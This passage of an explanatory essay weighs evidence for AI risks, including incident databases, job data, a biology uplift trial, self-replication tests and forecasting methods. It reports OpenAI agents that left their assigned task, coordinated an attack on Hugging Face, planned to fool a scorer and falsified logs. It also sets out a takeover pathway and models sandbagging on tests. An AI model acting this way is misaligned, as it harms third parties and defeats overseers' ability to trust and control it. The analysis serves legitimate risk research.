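Carlsmith's premises require that nearly all of humanity permanently loses power, but not that everybody dies, so his 5.1 per cent is not an estimate of the chance of extinction. He considers extinction one way this could happen, although Swoboda and colleagues describe his scenarios as ultimately leading to it. An AI might also gain control mainly by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services.

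*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes. People could still be alive after either of the last two. Disempowerment could also begin without a disaster, if governments and companies handed over one decision after another to AI systems until people had no realistic way to take them back.

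For a catastrophe to cause extinction, a series of events must occur. Something goes wrong and does damage, the damage spreads, attempts to stop it fail, and civilisation breaks down. Every group of survivors must then die out too. Sienicki and Sienicki say that each step needs its own argument, because evidence for one does not necessarily support the others. People live far apart and in very different conditions, so some might be able to adapt even to a worldwide disaster.

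The chance of extinction depends heavily on what fraction of the catastrophes in Carlsmith's argument would kill everyone. If half did, the chance of extinction by that route would be about 2.6 per cent by 2070. If one in ten did, it would be about 0.5 per cent. Both fractions are invented, and neither calculation includes extinction from a pathogen that people released on purpose.

An AI could cause human extinction without aiming at it. Carlsmith includes among the possible dangers an AI that is indifferent to the food, water, air and climate that people need. An AI that had already secured its power might have little reason to hunt down a few remote villages that could not threaten it, but the people there would still die if its activities ruined those necessities everywhere.

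## How well established are present-day AI harms?

Critics who reject extinction claims for lack of evidence often treat present-day harms as established fact. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues list misinformation, privacy hazards and the displacement of human creative work among the threats "happening now", but measure none of them. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp accuse longtermists of false precision and of drawing attention away from "AI's concrete harms today".

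The same demand for evidence applies to these harms. Somebody has to show that the harm happened, that AI caused it and how common it is, and good evidence on one of these points may not settle the others.

### Arrests, deepfakes and chatbots

**Wrongful decisions.** In August 2024, police in Florida reportedly arrested Robert Dillon because of a false match by facial recognition software. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists his case among 148 new entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms from AI.

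Facial recognition software only gives the police a lead, and officers decide whether to make an arrest. But if a false match leads them to arrest someone they would otherwise have had no reason to suspect, the match is a cause of the arrest, along with their failure to check it.

The software's error rate is not enough to work out how common such arrests are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, and that police search ten million photographs. Each search will produce about ten false matches on average. How many of those people are arrested depends on what officers do next, so a researcher would need records of every search and its consequences. The same problem arises with software that scores benefit claims for fraud. To count the honest claimants who lost money, a researcher would need to know which payments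 officials stopped and later restored, as well as the software's error rate.

**Sexual deepfakes** are realistic fake sexual images or videos of real people. In one case on Atherton's list, a court reportedly convicted a man in Egypt of blackmailing a relative with sexual content he had fabricated using AI. A conviction is better evidence than most of the list provides, since many entries describe allegations that no court has tested.

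AI's causal role is clearest here, because the software makes the harmful image itself. The blackmailer might have managed with ordinary photo-editing software, but would have needed more skill and time. AI's main effect is therefore probably to increase the number of people who can make such images. That number is hard to find out, because some victims never learn that the images exist and others keep quiet about them.

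**Harm to chatbot users.** Another entry concerns a web developer in Montreal who died by suicide in 2025. OpenAI allegedly failed to intervene in his or her conversations with ChatGPT before the death. The death is clearly a harm, but it is much harder to establish whether this person would have lived if the chatbot had replied differently. People in distress may turn to a chatbot because they are already in danger. The saved conversation can at least show whether the replies were dangerous.

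Counting users who die by suicide is a poor way to estimate how many deaths chatbots cause. If a chatbot has 100 million users, and ten in every 100,000 would die by suicide in a given year without it, 10,000 of its users will die by suicide that year even if it has no effect. A better study would compare users with similar people who do not use chatbots, or compare two versions of the same chatbot. It would also have to count suicides that a chatbot helped prevent, which the news rarely reports.

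### What the AI Incident Database counts

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors also look for cases. Booth (2026), a TIME reporter, calls it a crowd-sourced repository of media reports. Each incident gets a number, and the newest in mid-November 2026 was 1828. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that the database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024.

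That is an increase of 55 per cent, but it does not follow that AI became 55 per cent more dangerous. Roughly,

$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{uses of AI} \times \text{harms per use} \times \text{share of harms recorded}$$

If people used AI twice as much in 2025 and the database recorded the same share of harms, harms per use fell by 22 per cent. The count could also have risen because journalists became more interested in AI, even if use and harms stayed the same.

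The editors' choices also affect the count. Atherton's (2025) *AI Incident Roundup* for August to October of that year covered 101 incident numbers, compared with 148 for May to July 2026. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around the country's election, so he searched the local press and worked backwards. That search accounts for nearly a third of the increase between the two periods. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency.

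The date an incident enters the database can also be misleading. One entry added in 2026 was the wrongful arrest of a woman in Maryland in June 2021, which followed a facial recognition lead.

Incidents also vary widely in size. A Taiwanese gang allegedly using voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people counts as one incident, and so does a delivery robot crashing into a bus shelter in Chicago.

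The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that finds cases in news articles. It lists about 19,565 cases, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database, partly because it also includes "hazards". One entry is a lawsuit about whether OpenAI used a company's product database without permission. The OECD notes that media coverage of incidents has grown but has fallen as a share of all AI news.

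Better classification would help with some of these problems, but it would not reveal incidents that nobody reported. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of whether language models can classify the AI Incident Database's reports as consistently as expert reviewers.

A catalogue of press reports is good evidence that a kind of harm exists, since one well-documented case is enough. If the reports are accurate, it also gives a minimum number of cases. To learn how common the harm is, researchers need to count everyone harmed within a defined group. They have come much closer to doing this for AI's effects on jobs.

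### Entry-level jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It divided occupations into five groups by how easily language models could automate their tasks. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group.

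Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups. In the other three it grew by about 10 per cent. Employment of young people in exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace:

$$1-\frac{0.89}{1.10}\approx 19\%$$

The 19 per cent gap does not mean that 19 per cent of young workers lost their jobs, because some of it could come from people choosing or settling for different work. Suppose there are 100 young workers in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. If ten move from exposed jobs to other jobs, the gap is 18 per cent, although as many people have work as before. In the ADP sample, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 2 per cent, while it grew in every older age group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread job losses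 from AI. The gap among young workers opened mainly because firms hired fewer of them, and there was no sign that more were leaving or being dismissed.

The gap has been measured, but it is harder to say how much of it AI caused. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that many studies have mistaken the effects of remote work for those of AI. When everyone works from home, junior employees are harder to supervise and find it harder to learn from colleagues, so firms may prefer to hire experienced people.

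The timing gives this explanation some support. Deming (2026), in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022. In the four countries that Lambert and Schindler studied, the share of new hires going to junior workers was already about five percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT cannot have caused that part of the decline.

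Remote work and AI also affect largely the same occupations. Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They found a correlation of 0.77 between an occupation's exposure to AI and its exposure to remote work (1 would mean identical rankings). When they estimated the two effects separately, a large difference in either kind of exposure (two standard deviations) predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they estimated both effects together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often too small to distinguish from zero.

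They also found that firms and regions that had actually advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors. In another study, the economist Joshua Mask found that new workers in occupations suited to remote work earn less than other new workers, according to Temple University (2026). He found no consistent negative effect in occupations exposed to AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation on their own data. Before any adjustment, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for remote work reduced the gap only to 15 points. Even among jobs that are hard to do from home, which include highly exposed ones such as bank teller and receptionist, employment of young workers grew more slowly where exposure to AI was greater, which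 remote work cannot easily explain.

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, exposure to AI still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The two teams may disagree because they used different data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and classified people as junior partly by the position they were filling. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records and classified people by age.

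The strongest evidence that AI is a cause comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Claude to separate uses that replace a worker's effort from uses that assist the worker. Employment of young people fell in occupations where AI mostly replaces effort, with no similar pattern in those where it mostly assists. Neither remote work nor higher interest rates would obviously produce that difference.

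Education weakens their case more than remote work does. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the 18-point fall to about nine points. Adjusting for education, remote work and interest rates together leaves a fall of eight points, which is no longer statistically significant. This may mean that something other than AI has hurt the job market for graduates. But AI may be particularly good at the work that graduates learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

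The pandemic also complicates the comparison. Employment of young people in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to those in the least exposed jobs by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only returned it to its pre-pandemic level. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the figures every month, says the declines before 2024 were probably not due to AI.

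It is also unclear whether the ADP figures describe the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP sample but two points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey's figure is compatible with no gap. The two sources agree much better about professional, information and financial services, where the gap is 23 points in one and 21 in the other. Part of the difference in other sectors may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey.

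Young people have probably found it harder to start careers in office jobs that are exposed to AI, and AI is a plausible partial cause. But the 19 per cent figure does not measure the share of entry-level jobs that AI has destroyed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive facts rather than estimates of what AI caused. Lambert and Schindler also caution that their results do not rule out strong effects of AI on labour markets.

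### Why these harms are easier to act on

Sexual deepfakes and wrongful arrests after false face matches certainly happen, but we can't determine how often from incident counts. Some chatbots have given people dangerous replies, but the number of deaths they have caused is much less certain. Researchers know the size of the gap in entry-level jobs fairly well, at least among ADP's clients, but are unsure how much of it is a harm from AI.

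All four are more tractable than extinction, though not equally so.

| Threat | Who is harmed? | Who could prevent it? | How would they know that a remedy worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False face match | The person arrested | Police forces and software suppliers | Fewer wrongful arrests per search |
| Sexual deepfake | The person shown | People who make or share the images, and the companies whose services they use | Fewer new images and faster removal |
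| Chatbot harm | Particular users and their families | The company that runs the chatbot | Fewer dangerous replies, and fewer injuries among comparable users |
| Loss of entry-level jobs | Applicants, who usually cannot tell whether AI cost them a job | Employers and governments | Hiring recovers compared with similar jobs |
| Extinction | Everyone | AI developers and governments | Only from indirect signs |

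A police force could ban arrests based on a face match alone, then count wrongful arrests before and after the change. If the rule failed, the force could try another. The Japanese city of Toyooka did something similar on a small scale in November 2026, when a self-driving bus hit a stone wall during a trial. Nobody was hurt, and the city suspended the service until it had investigated the cause and confirmed the bus was safe.

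Job losses are the hardest of the four harms to establish, because when a firm hires fewer graduates, there is no record of whom it would otherwise have hired. The right remedy depends on the cause. Lambert and Schindler think that firms could solve much of the problem by learning to manage and train junior staff remotely, but that governments would need more dramatic policies if AI were mainly responsible. If firms tried the cheaper remedy first, and those that trained their remote juniors better began to hire more of them, that would strengthen the case for blaming remote work.

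Developers trying to prevent extinction have to learn from lesser failures and judge how much they can infer about more capable systems from faults in today's.

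## What evidence can make a speculative threat concrete?

Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that society cannot manage existential risks by reacting to failures. Useful evidence therefore has to come from individual steps in a threat, while no one has demonstrated the full sequence.

In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the chance of a catastrophic accident at a nuclear power station. Its analysts divided the accident into smaller, observable events, gave each a probability and combined the results. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) take inspiration from this study but think its methods would need significant changes to suit AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but this is harder for general-purpose AI systems, because they work in open-ended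 settings, their decisions are hard to interpret, and their errors can look like correct answers.

### How much one step adds

Suppose a catastrophe can happen by a certain route only if step $A$ happens first. Once somebody has seen $A$ happen, the probability of the whole route becomes

$$P(\text{route}\mid A)=\frac{P(\text{route})}{P(A)}$$

where $P(A)$ is the probability that the person gave to $A$ beforehand. Imagine two people who both give the route a 1 per cent chance. One was 90 per cent sure that $A$ would happen, so seeing it raises her estimate only to 1.1 per cent. The other gave $A$ a 10 per cent chance, and his estimate rises to 10 per cent. They agreed about the overall risk and they agree about what happened, but their estimates now differ by a factor of nine.

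The formula applies only if the observed event is step $A$. A system that succeeds in a laboratory with safeguards switched off may have completed only an easier version of that step. People learn less from a failed test than from a successful one, because a failure shows only that a particular system could not do something under particular conditions, and a later system may be able to do it.

### The evidence dilemma

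The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which arises because AI improves faster than researchers can study its effects. Governments that act too early may introduce ineffective or even harmful measures that may be hard to remove, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, serious damage may come first.

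Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence for harms from AI-generated media and for the use of AI to find weaknesses in software. For risks from future capabilities, however, researchers rely on modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory, so the dilemma is most acute for the threats that critics call speculative.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who doubts that AI calls for exceptional measures, worries more about acting too early than too late. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, he and his co-author describe the drawbacks of such intervention and argue for making society more resilient. One of their objections is that extraordinary measures restrict people because of "anticipated harms rather than realized or demonstrated ones", a passage Stephen Downes quotes on his website while disagreeing with the essay.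 The legal research institute LawAI argues that society "cannot afford to wait" until somebody has built very powerful AI, because governments will need years to build the institutions to oversee it.

These positions conflict less than they appear to. A government can hire experts, strengthen its power grid and decide which agency would handle an AI emergency without restricting what any company releases. These preparations would also help in many smaller disasters. But resilience usually means absorbing a shock and recovering. Preparations help against extinction only if they stop a disaster from spreading to everyone.

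### Novices in a biology laboratory

One step in an AI-assisted pandemic scenario is a chatbot helping someone do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this step in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Three of their five tasks formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how.

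A statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the safety filters that companies can use to block dangerous requests. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

Four people in the AI group completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times it, so a large effect in either direction remains possible.

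Hong and colleagues had assumed that 40.4 per cent of the AI group and 18.8 per cent of the internet group would finish. Because far fewer did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Specialists and superforecasters (people with a proven record on short-range forecasting questions) who were surveyed also overestimated the novices, predicting 27 per cent for the AI group and 12 per cent for the internet group.

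The results for partial progress were somewhat different. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 stages, and a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached each of 21 stages. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent grew cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

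The risk of an attack depends on how many people would try and how often they would succeed without AI, as well as on the multiplier. The trial provides no information about the first two, so even an exact multiplier would not give the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people try to make a dangerous pathogen and each has a one in 10,000 chance of success without AI. The expected number of successes is 0.1, and multiplying each person's chance by 1.4 raises it to 0.14. If only ten people try, it rises from 0.001 to 0.0014.

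The trial offers modest support for the claim that AI helps novices with laboratory work, but it did not test most of the other steps. Participants did not have to buy materials, equip a laboratory or combine the tasks into a complete project, and the experiment did not cover making a virus more dangerous or spreading one. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions.

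A sceptic can point out that the best models outperform experts on written biology tests, yet both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Models that scored well on tests had not turned novices into competent laboratory workers. Someone more worried can reply that the models date from mid-2025, that participants had only four hours of training in using them, and that 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

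Several AI companies faced the evidence dilemma in 2025, before the trial's results came out. They added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The trial does not show that they were wrong. The internet group's low success rate suggests that laboratory work is a considerable barrier, but the confidence interval is too wide to show how much AI lowers it.

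### Tests of self-replication

If an AI system copied itself to computers outside its developer's control, switching off the original would no longer stop it. RepliBench (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining money or computing power, copying out the model's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), starting to run on new machines, and continuing to run there for a long time.

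They tested five models on 20 groups of tasks. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the groups, but in only nine when it faced the hardest versions. Allowing ten attempts makes a model look more reliable than it is. One that succeeds only 10 per cent of the time will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts with probability

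$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%$$

Outside a test, the first failure might alert somebody.

The models could rent computers and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled with identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that these models did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, though they expected this could soon change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so its weaknesses are a poor guide to current models.

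The tests support the claim that AI systems can do parts of what self-replication requires. They don't show whether a model would try it without instructions, because the researchers told the models to do the tasks. They also don't show whether an escaped copy could gain power over people. A critic can add that passing separate exercises is easier than completing the whole sequence against a company's real defences. Even partial success matters to people who worry about a takeover, because being able to switch off a dangerous system is one of the main safeguards against one.

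Good test results often overstate how useful an AI system will be in practice, because tests leave out much of the real world's complexity. Tests might also miss a dangerous ability entirely because, according to Bengio and colleagues, models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

Governments can prepare for an escaped model without knowing how likely one is. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) imagine an unreleased model that copies itself to rented computers. A government can already ask who would notice, which agency would be responsible and whether officials could legally order the machines shut down. In a small pilot study, the researchers judged existing institutions less ready for a loss of control over AI than for AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological threats. The finding is tentative because they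 had rated only 13 of the 65 government capabilities on their list.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through a test of hacking skill, and each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and organised joint projects. Roughly 700 took part in the attack.

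These figures come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research. They found that many of the agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, so the agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. The agents soon worked out the required answers, but concluded that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

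Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. That is much better evidence than a company's own account, but it has limits. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period they would study and could remove confidential information from their report, though they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. OpenAI did not pay them, but it let them use about $400,000 worth of its models for free.

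The incident shows that large numbers of AI agents can go beyond their assignment and cooperate to attack a real company. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. Some risked failing their own tests to get information for the others. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries, all of them small trials.

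Most of the steps to a takeover remain undemonstrated. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In one of the most serious cases the investigators found, an agent proposed a malicious software change under a misleading description. Nothing in the findings suggests that the agents wanted to hurt anyone or hold on to power after the test, and the agents did not show that they could defeat people trying to stop them. Nobody has attributed damage close to the $1 trillion in Carlsmith's fourth premise to this attack.

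The biology trial, the self-replication tests and this intrusion do not show an AI system that intends or is able to cause human extinction.

Ajeya Cotra nevertheless considers the incident a major warning. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she compares it with earlier cases in which single agents cheated by editing a test or finding an answer file. Relative to those, she writes, it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within six months, the most capable agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They might then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually take control of its AI development. If governments and armed forces depended on those systems, the agents might be able to seize power.

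Her "50%" is not a probability, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance to a takeover. The remaining steps may also be much harder than those already taken. One reader listed ways AI might overpower people, including robots and biological weapons, and thought most would not be available within six months. Another took her six-month forecast to cover only the hidden operation, with the later steps taking longer.

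Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, draws the opposite lesson. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she argues that OpenAI neglected basic engineering that would have prevented the incident. In her view, describing the models as having autonomy or intent lets the company avoid responsibility while making its product look powerful. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, similarly called the episode primarily a public-relations story promoted by OpenAI in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*. He said this in July, before the investigators published their findings about the agents' cooperation and attempts to falsify records.

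Khlaaf may well be right that better isolation would have stopped the attack. Weak isolation explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not why they continued after recognising that the attack was outside their task. The transcripts show that they did, whether or not this is called "intent". Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, goes further, claiming that reporting and research have shown that the agents were not "cheating" or "hacking", only following a logical path that OpenAI had failed to block. The transcripts contradict the first part of this claim, because they record agents planning at length how to fool the scorer.

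Some of the disagreement comes from what people expected beforehand. Cotra lists five aspects of the incident that surprised her, including its scale and the agents' willingness to help one another. By the formula above, a surprising step should considerably raise a person's estimate of the whole risk. Thickstun already thought language models were becoming good at finding security weaknesses, so the break-in gave him little reason to change his mind. That reasoning doesn't apply to the agents' cooperation, because hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew how extensive it was until August.

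### Legal tests for acting before harm

The European Union's AI Act allows regulators to act before an AI harm occurs. If one of the most capable general-purpose models poses a "systemic risk", the company that provides it must assess and reduce that risk. The Act's definition includes risks that could spread widely because of a model's "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

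California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, uses a narrower test. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

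Mengesha and colleagues report that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, which helps the government plan for emergencies, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with an estimated likelihood below one in 100,000 a year.

| Rule | How likely must the harm be? | How large must it be? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Reasonably foreseeable" | Large in scale, with no fixed number |
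| California's SB 53 | "Foreseeable and material" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
| UK risk assessment, for emerging risks | At least one in 100,000 a year, and within two years | Officials rank risks by impact as well as likelihood |

Neither law gives a percentage for "foreseeable". In ordinary legal use, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same position would anticipate it, even if it is unlikely. "Material" excludes trivial risks but has no set number either. California's thresholds therefore apply to the size of the harm and leave its probability to judgement.

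Evidence about single steps can affect that judgement. The Hugging Face intrusion resembled two kinds of incident on California's list, a cyberattack without human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. Nobody reported 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, but a company whose agents now did something similar on a larger scale would find it hard to argue that it was unforeseeable. The biology trial is less decisive because either side could cite it when arguing about how much a chatbot adds to the danger.

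California's law also does not require anyone to decide whether AI could cause human extinction. Its threshold is 50 people, whereas Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10 per cent of the world's population, or about 800 million people. A company therefore has to consider much smaller disasters, for which better evidence exists, and some of the same precautions might prevent larger ones.

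These legal tests depend on the quality of the risk assessments behind them. The EU's Code of Practice, which explains how companies can meet their duties, calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling risk. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Code does not define these methods, and experts disagree about which ones qualify. A company is unlikely to foresee a new kind of danger if it looks only for those it already knows about.

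The British limits avoid vague words but can exclude serious threats. Ord's estimate of a one in ten chance of an AI catastrophe over a century averages about one in 1,000 a year, 100 times the minimum likelihood. Officials who accepted his figure would still leave the threat out if they thought the necessary AI was more than two years away. Predicting a specific disaster can also give false confidence. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading the disease, which happened with COVID-19.

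Several AI companies have adopted "if-then commitments", which reduce the need for forecasts. A company names a dangerous capability in advance and promises particular safeguards if a model reaches it. For example, it might promise stronger protection for a model's weights once the model can give substantial help with a biological weapon. The company can then delay costly safeguards until there is evidence of one step toward a catastrophe, without having to predict when that evidence will arrive or how likely the whole catastrophe is.

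The promise is useful only if the company notices that a model has reached the threshold and then acts as promised. Mengesha and colleagues warn that thresholds differ substantially between companies, that outsiders cannot reliably confirm when a model has crossed one, and that competition tends to undermine voluntary restraint. They want governments to be able to check and enforce the commitments. Inspectors would still depend on tests, and a model that recognised a test might perform below its true ability and score under the threshold.

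## How can forecasts of an unprecedented event be judged?

If-then commitments let a company postpone estimating how likely a catastrophe is. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing one needs that estimate, because cost-benefit calculations such as Shulman and Thornley's begin with a probability. We cannot test forecasts of human extinction the way we test a weather forecaster's, by comparing years of forecasts with the weather that followed.

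### What makes a forecast checkable

A checkable forecast specifies an event, a deadline, a probability and a resolution rule for deciding whether the event happened. "AI could have devastating consequences" has none of these. An invented example with all four is "There is a 30 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI-assisted attack will cut off a million people's electricity for a day, according to the grid operator."

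The hardest part is often setting the rule for deciding whether the event has happened. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, more than 1,300 forecasters together gave a 96 per cent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Metaculus would settle the question by how well AI did in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96 per cent estimate but thought this definition was too weak to matter much for policy.

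A broader definition would be closer to what governments care about, but harder to check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), points out that forecasting websites have to choose narrow, verifiable targets. Narrow targets are easier to reach, so forecasts on these websites are probably earlier than those from surveys that use broader definitions.

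Hubinger estimates a more than 10 per cent chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade. The event and deadline are clear, but the estimate covers every probability from just over 10 per cent to near-certainty, and nobody would be left to record the event if it happened.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the forecast events happen. If a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance to each of 200 events and about 20 of them happen, her 10 per cent forecasts are well calibrated.

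Good calibration does not guarantee useful forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 cardinals electing one of themselves pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one in 100 wins. Another gives five front-runners 10 per cent each and the other 95 about 0.5 per cent each. If a front-runner wins, her forecast was much more informative, but her calibration looks worse because one of the five cardinals she gave a 10 per cent chance won, which is 20 per cent of them.

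The Brier score takes account of both calibration and informativeness. For a single forecast it is

$$(f-y)^2$$

where $f$ is the stated probability, and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Forecasters are compared on their average over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. If a front-runner becomes pope, the forecaster who treated all the cardinals alike scores 0.0099 and the other scores 0.0085, so the more useful forecast wins.

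### Rare events

If the true chance of an event is $p$, the average Brier score of someone who says $f$ is

$$p(1-p)+(f-p)^2$$

The first term comes from luck, so no forecaster can reduce it. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. A forecaster who says 1 per cent when the true chance is 0.1 per cent is ten times too high, but her penalty is only $0.009^2 = 0.000081$. The penalty for saying 60 per cent when the true chance is 50 per cent is over 120 times as large.

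A forecaster can therefore score well overall while judging rare events poorly. In another example from Paleka and colleagues, half the questions are like coin tosses and half are about events with a 5 per cent chance. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses scores 0.125, while one who has some skill with the coin tosses but no special knowledge of the rare events scores about 0.1.

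The logarithmic score, another common measure, penalizes underestimates of rare events much more heavily. A forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages forecasters who are unsure about a risk to report the higher end of their range.

Narayanan and Kapoor also imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always states it, and the other does the same except when it is below 1 per cent, in which case he says 1 per cent. If the two forecast different sets of events, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster had the better Brier score. They conclude that a habit of overestimating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

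This claim is too strong for rare events in general, because a researcher could look only at the second forecaster's 1 per cent forecasts, rather than comparing overall scores, and count how many of the events happened. On Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions, about 0.5 per cent of them would happen. Around 1,000 of these forecasts would start to expose the error, which would require about 100,000 forecasts in total.

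Even that method needs many similar events with known outcomes, and extinction can happen only once. If one person puts the risk at 10 per cent and another at 0.1 per cent, both expect humanity to survive, so its survival would be very weak evidence of who was right.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against extinction probabilities

Forecasters usually justify a probability with past cases, a tested theory or their own track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three are missing for extinction from AI, and that governments should therefore not base policy on estimates of its probability.

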